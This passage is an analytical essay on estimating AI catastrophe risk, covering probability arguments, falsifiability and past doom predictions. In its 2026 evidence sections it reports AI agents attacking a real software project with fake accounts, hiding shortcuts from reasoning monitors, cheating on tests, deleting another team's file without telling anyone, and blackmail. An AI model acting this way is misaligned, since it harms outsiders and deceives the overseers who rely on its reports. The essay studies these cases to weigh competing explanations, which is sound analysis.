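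Readers can use this to test their own estimates by calculating the chance of catastrophe from a list of things that must go wrong, then the chance of survival from a list of things that must go right. The two answers should add up to 100%. In the museum they add up to 12.5%, so at least one of the lists overstates how powerful or how necessary a safeguard is. Carlsmith rewrote his argument in terms of things going well and got about 95% for survival, but he deliberately kept his figures consistent across the versions, so the agreement is only weak confirmation.

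For AI, both kinds of list are partly right. Any one of the four survival stories would be enough, but most of Soares's requirements are conditions for the alignment story, so they belong inside that layer. Suppose someone gives a technical plateau a 20% chance, a cultural plateau 30% and oversight 20%, and thinks alignment needs three things to go right, each with a 60% chance given the ones before it. Alignment then has a chance of 0.6³, or about 22%, and the risk that all four stories fail is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.78 × 0.8, or about 35%.

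Soares admits that his requirements are correlated, mainly because a civilisation competent enough to meet one would probably meet others. If the requirements were independent and each had an 80% chance of being met, the chance of survival would be 11% with ten requirements and 1% with twenty. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that humanity proves competent and meets every requirement, and that otherwise it has a 75% chance of meeting each one independently. Each requirement still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of survival is now 25% with ten requirements and 20% with twenty. Soares accepts that listing more problems can't push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

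*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* suggests that listing ways for things to go wrong can inflate a risk, just as listing necessary steps can shrink it. If ten independent routes to catastrophe each have a modest-looking 10% chance, the total risk is 65%. Harms gives a similar example in his criticism of Bentham's Bulldog. Someone who considers each of the next hundred years separately, and decides that a 99% chance of surviving AI feels reasonable for each, ends up with a 63% risk over the century. Nobody has evidence about the year 2093 that could distinguish 99% from 99.99%, but using 99.99% for every year would bring the total risk down to 1%.

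A missing step is harder to notice than an unnecessary one, because leaving it out has the same effect as giving it a probability of 100%. One reader of Soares's list complained that it omits the chance that an early misaligned AI tries to defeat humanity and loses. Carlsmith warns that a short argument can hide several conditions in one premise. Before comparing two estimates, it helps to check whether each author has included every step that the other considers doubtful.

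### The chance that the argument itself is flawed

Even a careful calculation may rest on a bad argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a safety report that puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion. That figure is only the probability of disaster if the report's argument is sound. In full,

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

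Here X is the disaster and A is the claim that the argument is sound, meaning that its theory, model and calculations contain no serious mistake. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. The total risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report.

One such flaw was in the safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Physicists had argued that the collider was safe partly because cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions, and the Earth is still here. But if such collisions did destroy planets, anyone able to make this argument would live on a planet that had survived by luck. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this gap and corrected the argument.

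Ord and colleagues point out that doubt about an argument also lowers extremely high estimates. Suppose that the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* implies a 95% risk if it is sound, that it has a 40% chance of being sound, and that the risk is 5% if it isn't. The total is

0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.38 + 0.03 = 0.41

This is far below 95%, but far above the 5% that a critic might go back to after finding the argument doubtful. The total depends most on the chance that the argument is sound. Raising that chance from 40% to 80% increases the total to 77%. The risk if the argument fails also matters, because people could still misuse AI or lose control of it in some other way. If the chance that the argument is sound stays at 40%, raising this other risk from 5% to 20% increases the total to 50%.

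The formula changes extremely optimistic estimates even more. The strong optimist in the table gets a risk of 0.01%. If there is a 10% chance that this calculation is badly wrong, and the risk in that case is 10%, the total risk is about 1%, a hundred times as high.

Carlsmith's 40% for the difficulty of building safe systems already includes his doubts about that premise, so reducing his total because the premise might be false would count those doubts twice. The correction should cover only what the original figure left out, such as a hidden step or a survival story that nobody considered.

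### Why 99% is so hard to justify

Suppose catastrophe is certain if an argument is sound, and the risk is 5% if it isn't. To reach a total risk of 99%, someone would have to be about 98.9% sure that the argument is sound. If the 5% were instead 50%, they would still have to be 98% sure. Finding every premise convincing rarely justifies that much confidence, because people often find flawed arguments convincing.

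Yampolskiy goes further, putting the risk at 99.99%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), which also quotes Hinton calling all such estimates wild guesses. Even if Yampolskiy thought the risk would still be 50% if his reasoning were wrong, he could reach 99.99% only by putting the chance of a serious flaw in that reasoning at one in 5,000 or less. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. That estimate covers only flaws bad enough for a retraction, in a field where scientists can run experiments. Arguments about machines that nobody has built are presumably wrong much more often.

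More arguments can justify more confidence if they are independent. If two independent arguments each imply a 95% risk and each have a 40% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. The total risk then rises from 41% with one argument to about 63% with both. The second argument adds much less if both depend on the same claim about how training shapes an AI's goals, as the counting argument and the comparison with evolution may do.

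Harms accepts that the book alone shouldn't make anyone nearly certain. He thinks a non-expert who finishes it as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares "is making an error", because their pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions and finding none. Their failed search is also evidence, but like the lack of a refutation, it is weak evidence if a solution would be hard to find.

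## Find what the argument predicts and compare it with what AI systems do

Arguments alone leave most people far from certain about AI risk. Evidence from existing AI systems could shift their views further, but only if the argument predicts something about those systems. Critics say it doesn't, because its defenders say they expected whatever an AI does.

### What a theory has to rule out

The philosopher Karl Popper made falsifiability the mark of a scientific theory in the 1930s. He had noticed how easily followers of the psychologist Alfred Adler could explain anything people did. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who risks his life to save the child. A follower of Adler could attribute both acts to feelings of inferiority, by saying that the first man needed to prove he dared to kill and the second needed to prove he dared to jump in.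 Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, implied that the Sun bends starlight by a definite amount, and astronomers' measurements during the 1919 eclipse could have contradicted it.

Popper's test is limited because nobody can test a theory by itself. As the physicist Pierre Duhem had already pointed out, a prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions, and when it fails, one of those may be at fault. In the 1840s the planet Uranus was not where Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, dropped the assumption that they knew all the planets, and calculated where an unknown one would have to be. Observers found Neptune there in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also differed from the prediction, astronomers proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, but nobody found it. Einstein's theory later explained Mercury's orbit without one.

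It is acceptable to rescue a theory by changing an assumption, as long as someone can check the new one. The claim that training gives AIs harmful goals doesn't by itself imply that a particular chatbot will misbehave this week. That prediction also assumes that the chatbot could gain something by misbehaving and doesn't realise that people are watching. If it behaves well, a defender of the claim may say that it knew it was being watched. This could be an acceptable rescue, because researchers can look for signs that the chatbot recognised the test. It becomes an excuse if the defender repeats it regardless of what the researchers find.

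### The charge that the theory fits any behaviour

Barnett and colleagues think Yudkowsky and Soares make excuses of this kind. Every day millions of people use AIs in situations that weren't in their training, often with new tools, yet people rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this is weak evidence, since developers trained the AI until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that we could say the same about a coworker who brings in homemade cookies. Many goals could lead someone to share food, including a plan to poison everybody, but we shouldn't believe in a plot without specific evidence of one.

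The cookie example is a good reply to anyone who treats friendliness as a sign of hidden malice, but it is less helpful against Yudkowsky and Soares, who claim only that friendliness tells us little. We trust the coworker mainly because we know a lot about people, and hardly any of them poison their colleagues. We have no such experience of superintelligences. The coworker also didn't go through a long training process that rewarded appearing generous.

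The critics have a stronger argument about bad behaviour. In their online material, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of case, including Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks, the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT flattering its users after an update. They say a theory of "alien drives" predicts exactly these cases. Barnett and colleagues object that blackmail, cheating, bigotry and flattery are all human failings, so the list fits a theory of "human drives" better.

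This dispute is partly about what "alien" means. It could mean that an AI's behaviour looks strange, or that its causes are unlike human motives even if the behaviour looks familiar. An actor can play a jealous husband without being jealous. The list is evidence against defenders if they mean strange behaviour, but it is hardly evidence either way if they mean strange causes. In that case, they need to describe something an AI with human-like motives would not do.

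Matthew Barnett had pressed MIRI on this before he co-wrote the essay. He argued that anyone whose understanding of AI justifies great confidence in catastrophe should be able to make new predictions about the time before the catastrophe. Others could then test that understanding. A vague prediction would not allow such a test. Yudkowsky's essay *The Power of Intelligence* (2007), for example, implies that an AI can earn money over the internet and be charismatic. Those were bold claims at the time, but they were about what some AI can do, so no number of dull chatbots without money would have shown them to be false.

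### Testable against which rival?

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a theory is testable only relative to a rival. He had in mind a well-known cartoon of a dog sitting calmly in a burning room. Someone who warns the dog that the fire will kill it also predicts that the flames will spread and the room will get hotter. Those predictions are a good test of the warning if a neighbour thinks the fire will go out by itself. But if the neighbour agrees that the fire will spread and still expects the dog to survive, both expect the same things until the end, so the predictions can't show which of them is right.

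Kokotajlo thinks people worried about AI made testable predictions in this sense. They expected general-purpose AI within a lifetime and thought it would act as an agent rather than a passive tool, when most people expected neither. An optimist who now accepts both points but expects AI to be safe makes the same predictions about the near future as the worriers. Kokotajlo argues that if this makes the worriers' theory untestable, the optimist's theory is equally untestable.

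The Bayes factor shows why he is right about this. Its denominator is the probability of the evidence if the claim is false, and the claim may be false in several ways. Suppose the chance of seeing an agent deceive someone this year is 80% if AIs have harmful goals, but only 10% if AIs will always be passive tools. Seeing such deception then favours harmful goals over passive tools by a factor of 8. If AIs are instead agents with ordinary, correctable faults, the chance may also be 80%, and the factor is 1. A defender who reports a factor of 8 to someone who never believed in passive tools is comparing the claim with a view that person doesn't hold.

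One critic objected that testability isn't always symmetric. If Jesus returned tomorrow, this would refute those who say he never will, but if he doesn't, that doesn't count against believers. Kokotajlo answered that it counts slightly against them each day. This is correct if believers say how likely his return is on any given day. If they put the chance at 1 in 10,000, a century without his return should lower a credence of 50% to below 3%. If they give no rate, nobody can calculate how much their credence should fall. The claim that an AI will turn on people once it is "smart enough" has the same weakness until someone says roughly how smart that is.

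### Predicting the end but not the path

Yudkowsky answers demands for early predictions by saying that end points can be easier to predict than the steps before them. A beginner playing against the chess program Stockfish can't predict its moves but can be sure it will win. Likewise, nobody can predict when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it will last an hour is less than one in a billion billion.

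These examples show that we can sometimes know how something will end without knowing how it will get there, but in both, people have excellent evidence for the ending. Stockfish has beaten people in huge numbers of games, and physicists have watched vast numbers of atoms decay. Barnett also complained that the chess comparison leaves too much unspecified. It assumes that all of humanity is one player, that the AI is the other and wants to win, and that only one of them can. It's unclear whether winning means killing the loser or just getting more resources.

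Theories that predict an outcome usually also predict what will happen along the way. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky on the nights before, though she may not know its colour, which her theory doesn't cover. Climate scientists who forecast the average temperature in 2100 can't forecast next month's weather, but they do forecast averages for 2040 and 2070, and people would be suspicious if they didn't. Even the theory of radioactive decay, which can't predict when a particular atom will decay, predicts how much of a large sample will remain after a minute.

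The AI risk argument includes a theory of how training shapes goals, and developers are training AIs now. The argument should therefore predict something about how those systems go wrong and what happens when people try to correct them. It doesn't have to predict details such as which company will be ahead in 2028.

A defender can answer that the danger has no visible early stage, because an AI would hide its goals until it could win. This position is coherent, and some things in nature do change suddenly at a threshold. But anyone who says that no earlier observation could reveal the danger also gives up earlier observations as support, and must rely entirely on theoretical arguments such as counting possible goals. Those arguments might justify serious worry, but it is much harder to see how they alone could justify 95% confidence.

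### What growing confidence gives away

Some defenders have become more pessimistic over the years, partly because of how AI has developed. If so, they must have been open to becoming less pessimistic, because Bayes' rule requires today's credence to equal the average of the credences a person might have after the next observation:

credence now = P(E) × credence if E happens + P(not E) × credence if E doesn't happen

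Suppose a defender is 60% confident that advanced AI will have harmful goals, and thinks there is a 70% chance that the next model will misbehave in a safety test. If bad behaviour would raise the defender's confidence to 66%, good behaviour has to lower it to 46%, since 0.7 × 66% + 0.3 × 46% = 60%. A defender who would go up to 66% after bad behaviour but stay at 60% after good behaviour is breaking the rule.

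The two changes need not be equal. Someone who was 99% sure of seeing misbehaviour would change their mind very little if they saw it, but a great deal if they didn't. Catching an AI plotting, on the other hand, would be strong evidence of the threat, but one more polite conversation might lower the defender's credence by only a thousandth of a percentage point. The total effect of billions of conversations a year is hard to judge because many of them are nearly identical, but there is no good reason to assume it is zero.

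The extreme charge that the book's theory is strictly unfalsifiable also fails by Yudkowsky and Soares's own standard, because they present six kinds of AI misbehaviour as support for the theory. If those cases count in its favour, a world in which Claude never blackmailed anyone and Grok never praised Hitler would have counted against it. Critics may still fairly ask whether Yudkowsky and Soares would have said so at the time.

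Both sides can make the mistake of deciding what a theory predicted after seeing the result. A reader can catch this by imagining the opposite result and writing down what the same person would have said about it. If someone would say that a model that cheats has bad goals, and that a model that doesn't cheat is clever enough to hide them, then whether a model cheats doesn't test their theory. Optimists make the same mistake if they dismiss every incident as an early problem that will be fixed and treat every month without incidents as proof that alignment works.

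### Three explanations for misbehaviour

To find out what present AIs can tell us, we need rivals that people actually hold:

- **Alien goals.** Training gives AIs goals that people neither chose nor share. Faults should keep returning in new forms after developers suppress them, and good behaviour should depend partly on whether the AI thinks people are watching.
- **Learned faults.** AIs learn from an enormous amount of human writing and pick up human vices from it. Their misbehaviour should look familiar, with excuses, flattery and cheating under pressure, and it should change when the data change.
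- **Fixable faults.** Training sometimes rewards the wrong thing, and developers can correct this once they notice. Faults should become rarer from one version to the next, and rarest at the companies that work hardest on them.

The explanations can overlap, because a fault that comes from data may also be fixable. To compare them, suppose one is the main reason AIs misbehave. Only the explanation that the faults are fixable would be good news. Barnett and colleagues suggest that if superintelligent humans would be acceptable, so would superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans. But many humans with unlimited power have behaved terribly, and a superintelligence with ordinary human vices could disempower everyone else.

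### An attack on a real software project

The most serious evidence of 2026 comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In July, AISI found that agents had targeted real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of its 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge with several models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

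The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. Mythos 5 went beyond the task in 9 of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, according to AISI (2026). iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the developer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

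A natural defence is that the model thought the situation was a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and four colleagues tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) by replaying the situation in a simulated copy. They found that the model often did reason that its targets were part of the test, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Mythos 5 behaved worst, but models from other companies gave similar results.

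People who believe in alien goals can point out that the model knew the attack was harmful and carried it out anyway. They expect a superintelligence to know what is moral without that knowledge affecting its actions. However, the model was pursuing the goal the testers had given it, not a strange purpose of its own. The excuse was also very human, since people who want to do harm often persuade themselves that nobody real will suffer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task as the two alignment problems behind this and similar incidents. We would also expect both problems if training rewarded success and rarely punished side effects.

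The later results also fit more than one explanation. Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's tests, as someone who thinks the faults can be fixed would predict. But they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested.

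The fault got worse for a while at OpenAI. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. In these fully simulated tests, the model invented false identities to deceive developers. This counts against the claim that every version is safer than the last, though developers may still be able to fix the fault later.

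The attack is also easy to overinterpret. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that evidence for one step towards catastrophe doesn't necessarily support the whole path. Mythos 5 was willing to harm outsiders, but one volunteer stopped it by saying no.

### Shortcuts that went out of sight

Developers often read a model's written reasoning to check whether it is cheating. In October, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a Google training run that had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less, but that figure overstates any drop in the shortcuts it took, because the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

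Someone who expects AI systems to have alien goals would have predicted that punishing visible signs of a fault hides the fault, but so would anyone who has managed people. If a company fines its staff for mentioning unpaid invoices in meetings, managers will soon hear less about unpaid invoices. The result also fits the view that such faults can be fixed, because training changed exactly what the penalty measured, and Google noticed the mistake. Google cited the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

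The finding matters more for how we read other evidence. A low rate of visible misbehaviour is reassuring only if training hasn't made misbehaviour harder to see. Anyone citing such a rate needs to know whether the model's training used the same signs of misbehaviour that the test counts.

### How often models cheat

Cheating is the fault with the most data. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a larger experiment, in which the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. When nobody told the models not to cheat, 37.1% of their apparent successes involved cheating, such as looking up the answer online.

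Strict instructions, with a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. People who think AI's faults are fixable will emphasise that a few sentences removed about three quarters of the problem. Others will point out that eight models still cheated under the strictest instructions, that the instructions made four models cheat more, and that the cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure. If AI systems had alien goals, we would expect their faults to change form when blocked, but students who are determined to cheat also switch methods when a teacher takes away their phones.

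In December the security firm Gray Swan published cheating rates for ordinary office and programming tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the average share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that was asked to free up shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using, and didn't report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%, but Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates.

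This is the best recent evidence that the faults can be fixed. If current training methods made cheating unavoidable, it would be surprising for one model to cheat almost 80 times as often as another. Some companies seem to have worked out how to reduce it. The evidence is far from conclusive, because the models differ in size as well as in training, and those that cheat less may just be better at recognising a test. Cheating that developers don't catch may also have wider effects. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions research by Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously in other ways.

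It isn't clear how much of this behaviour comes from human writing. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reports that most safety-related traits of Gemini models seem to come from initial training on text and fine-tuning on example answers, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. This surprised the researchers, who don't claim that it holds for other companies' models. The finding slightly supports the view that the faults are learned, but also that they can be fixed, since developers choose the example answers.

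### When models behave well

Bad behaviour by AI systems gets reported more, so a fair comparison has to include tests that models passed. Google built tests to tempt Gemini 4 Argon into sabotaging the systems that monitor AI safety. Dragan and Popa report that it didn't sabotage them, though in rare cases during training it had tried to game its grading.

All three explanations allow for this result, but they don't make it equally likely. If faults are fixable, a carefully trained model would probably pass, say with a 95% chance. If the model has alien goals, its chance of passing depends on whether it recognises the tests. Suppose it is equally likely to recognise them or not, and would pass 90% of the time if it did and 60% if it didn't. Its overall chance of passing is then 75%, and the Bayes factor for alien goals against fixable faults is 75/95, or about 0.8. The pass is therefore weak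 evidence against alien goals, as defenders say, but they would be wrong to treat it as no evidence.

Much larger samples can mislead. After several of its models broke into real computer systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as bad. That is fewer than one in 100 million transcripts, while Mythos 5 overstepped in about one in five of AISI's runs. The rates differ so much mainly because most of the transcripts gave the model no chance to break into anything. An estimate of how often a model will misuse an opportunity should be based on the number of opportunities it had, rather than the total number of transcripts.

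### What the evidence adds up to

The table gives a rough chance of each finding under each explanation. The figures are illustrative, and readers can replace them with their own.

| Finding | Alien goals | Learned faults | Fixable faults | Bayes factor, alien v. learned | Bayes factor, alien v. fixable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model attacks outsiders to finish its task and makes bad excuses | 60% | 60% | 50% | 1.0 | 1.2 |
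| A penalty on written reasoning leads to more hidden shortcuts | 80% | 80% | 70% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Cheating rates range from 0.8% to 62.8%, with two companies far ahead | 50% | 60% | 75% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| A model doesn't sabotage monitoring when tempted | 75% | 85% | 95% | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Together, the four findings favour each of the other explanations over alien goals by a factor of about 1.4. Someone who began by thinking all three equally probable would lower alien goals from 33% to about 27%, and someone who began at 80%, with the rest split evenly, would end at about 74%. If the observed range of cheating rates were only 30% likely under alien goals, instead of 50%, the 33% would fall to about 18%. None of these calculations would turn a believer into a sceptic, or the reverse. They also multiply the findings together as if they were independent, which exaggerates their combined weight if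 the same hidden factor, such as models recognising tests, affects several of them.

The factors are close to 1 because people on all sides have had years to adjust their views to the same AI systems. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found the same pattern when it used language models to compare arguments about AI risk from an interview podcast. It examined 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and classified the conclusions as contradictory in 82% of them. The speakers disagreed mostly about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about current facts. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy largely agree about what today's systems can do, but disagree about how quickly abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure.

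A reader who finds any of these incidents decisive should therefore check which claim it counts against. The attack by Mythos 5 is strong evidence against the view that a well-trained AI would never knowingly harm a stranger, but it tells us very little about whether such behavior comes from alien goals or bad habits.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

A better test would measure how models behave when they don't detect that they are being tested. Researchers could take the newer Claude models that attack less often, make the scenario impossible to tell from real work or suppress the model's awareness of being tested, and see whether the improvement lasts. Suppose the improvement has an 80% chance of disappearing under alien goals, 60% under learned faults, since people also behave worse in private, and 20% under fixable faults. Someone who now gives alien goals a 27%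 chance would raise that to about 42% if the improvement disappeared and lower it to about 11% if it lasted, a larger change than all four findings in the table produced.

To tell alien goals from learned faults, researchers could train a model on text with most examples of lying, cheating and making excuses removed. If the model no longer made excuses for harmful actions, the excuses probably came from human writing. If it still cheated whenever cheating earned a reward, the cheating came from later training. The experiment would be expensive with the largest models but possible with smaller ones.

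The clearest sign of alien goals would be an AI that repeatedly pursued something that served neither its task nor any human motive. An example would be an agent that does bookkeeping for one firm and web design for another, and in both jobs secretly uses spare computing power to produce the same meaningless pattern. This behavior would be very improbable if Barnett and colleagues' theory of human drives were correct. The best evidence that faults can be fixed would still be a repair that lasts in a much stronger model.

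Defenders have named some signs in advance, but most don't help with this choice. Kokotajlo's examples are that AI would be general-purpose and would act as an agent. These count against people who expected neither, but by 2026 hardly any informed critic still holds that view. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast their theory with the view that "it's easy to make AIs nice". This commits them to some extent, because several generations of increasingly capable models without blackmail, cheating or dangerous flattery would support the view they reject. They could make the commitment useful by stating how many such generations would lower their credence, and by how much.

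Critics of the argument also make predictions. Barnett and colleagues think the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and cheating, and they expect developers to keep fixing faults as they appear. It would be strong evidence against their view if a model that had passed every test turned out to have a hidden plan to gain power, or if a fault got worse over several versions despite determined efforts to remove it. GPT-6 Astra's higher attack rate was one change for the worse, and running the next few OpenAI models through the same simulations will show whether the rate keeps rising.

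## Compare past predictions of catastrophe and the record of forecasters

Tests may take years to show which explanation of AI systems' faults is right, so both sides also appeal to history. Critics list predicted catastrophes that never came, while defenders recall warnings that the authorities ignored. Each side is choosing a reference class, the set of past cases that people compare with a new case to get a starting probability.

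Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* is a sceptic's history of such predictions. It dates the first popular fear of this kind to the years just after the First World War, when many people thought ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. Its later examples include overpopulation, nuclear winter and AI. The article grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately from the pattern. This is good advice because the best-known predictions failed for very different reasons.

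### Russell's three futures

In his essay "The Future of Mankind", the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something quite unforeseeable occurred, one of three things would happen by the end of the twentieth century: humanity would die out, it would fall back into barbarism after a huge loss of population, or a single world government would control all the major weapons. An internet user who compared this argument with the one about AI dated it to 1961. But UnHerd (2021) dates it to 1950, which fits The Japan Times (2016), where the deadline is about 50 years after Russell wrote. The user may have been thinking of Russell's later book on the same danger, *Has Man a Future?* (1961).

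Russell made the core of the argument even earlier, in August 1945, before Japan surrendered. In his response to the atomic bomb, included in *Civilization and the Bomb, 1944–47*, a volume of his collected papers, he argued for forcing states into a world government. He thought that rival states with such weapons would sooner or later fight, that the war would destroy civilisation or kill everyone, and that only a world government could keep the weapons out of rival hands.

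There was a case against Russell's view from the start. In October 1945 George Orwell suggested in a newspaper column that a few huge states would each get the bomb and tacitly agree not to use it on one another. The next year the strategist Bernard Brodie argued that the main job of armed forces would be to prevent wars rather than win them. But neither could prove that fear of retaliation would keep the peace for decades, so a fair-minded reader in 1950 might well have found Russell more convincing.

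The century ended without a nuclear war or a world government. Russell had left out that possibility, and Cappelen and colleagues may likewise have left one out of their four survival stories. Luck probably also helped prevent a nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov reportedly refused to approve the launch of a nuclear torpedo from his submarine. In 1983 another Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm.

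We can't tell how much luck was involved in going 50 years without a nuclear war. If the chance of such a war was 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for 50 years was 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%. At 3% a year, the chance of avoiding one was still 22%. The outcome was less than three times as likely at the lower risk, so it is fairly weak evidence that the danger was small.

By 1967 Russell had put the claim differently, calling it "practically certain that the next serious war will exterminate the human race" in *The Last Essay*. This version has no deadline and, like the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, depends on a condition that nobody has yet met, so the failure of his earlier prediction doesn't refute it. Research on how much of the world a nuclear war would leave habitable counts against it, and Palladium reports that experts have no widely accepted case that nuclear weapons would destroy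 even civilisation.

### Malthus and the famines

In 1798 the English clergyman Thomas Malthus argued that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, while food production can at best grow by the same fixed amount every 25 years. At those rates, after 200 years there would be 256 times as many people but only 9 times as much food. Malthus expected continual hunger, disease and vice, rather than one great famine, to hold the population down to what farmers could feed, so that the poor could never become much better off.

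The Marquis de Condorcet had already given part of the answer in a book published in 1795, suggesting that people would choose to have fewer children. Malthus knew the book and rejected the idea, partly on moral grounds. Optimists couldn't describe the fertilisers, machines and crops that would multiply harvests, because nobody had invented them. Much of their case was that some solution would be found, and several were. The world's population has grown from about 1 billion in 1800 to more than 8 billion, and people are on average much better fed. In most countries, families became smaller as they became richer.

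Malthus's successors attached dates to their predictions. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the zoologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in the 1970s. Farmers had already begun to plant higher-yielding wheat, and India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. Famines did occur in the 1970s, notably in Bangladesh, but they were far smaller than the general collapse Ehrlich expected.

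The pessimists were wrong because of options they had dismissed or couldn't have known about. Their theory was still reasonable, because for most of history before Malthus, extra food had led to more people rather than richer ones. Then technology changed the conditions. Critics who expect AI to be safe because earlier technologies were safe could likewise be relying on a pattern that no longer holds.

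Palladium also counts *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which warned of pollution and resource depletion, among the failures. But the book's main conclusion was that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years if existing trends continued, so its deadline is still decades away. Not all of those trends did continue. Palladium itself describes how wealthy countries made industry clean up its waste in the 1970s, and how manufacturers replaced the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A warning that leads people to remove a danger can look like a false alarm afterwards.

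### Setting fire to the air

During the Second World War, some of the physicists building the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. A hot enough explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released would heat the neighbouring air, and if that ignited too, the reaction could spread around the planet. Hans Bethe dismissed the idea immediately. Arthur Compton reportedly said that even the slightest chance of it would be a reason to stop all work on the bomb.

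Most people would have replied that the idea was absurd, but the physicists had a better answer. They could calculate whether burning air would gain energy faster than it lost it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up a version of this calculation in August 1946. In their model, the air gains energy from fusion and loses it mainly because fast-moving electrons give off radiation, which escapes. The reaction can spread only if

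energy lost per second ÷ energy gained per second < 1

Wherever they were unsure of a quantity, they chose the most dangerous value. For example, they assumed that all the energy from each fusion stayed where it could heat the air. The ratio still never fell below 1, although it dropped below 3 at the highest temperatures. Reaching those temperatures in a large enough volume of air would have required far bigger bombs than anyone was then considering.

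This report came a year after the first test, which took place on 16 July 1945. According to Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Bethe said in a 1991 interview that physicists had ruled out ignition beforehand, so Enrico Fermi was joking when he took bets on whether the test would end life on Earth. Teller sounded slightly less sure, writing in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had needed to extrapolate further from known facts. The 1946 report also ends by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

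A calculation settled whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and later work confirmed the result. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood found that even the oceans could burn only if they held twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as they do and were ignited by a bomb of 20 million megatons. But weapons scientists sometimes calculated wrongly, so a safety argument needs to allow for the chance that it is flawed. In 1954 they expected a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because a form of lithium they had thought nearly inert took part in the reaction.

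No comparable calculation exists for AI. Physicists in the 1940s understood the forces between nuclei well, but nobody has an equation for the goals that training will produce. Anyone who cites the fear of igniting the atmosphere as another predicted catastrophe that never happened should therefore explain what corresponds to the energy balance in the case of AI.

### An alarm that proved right

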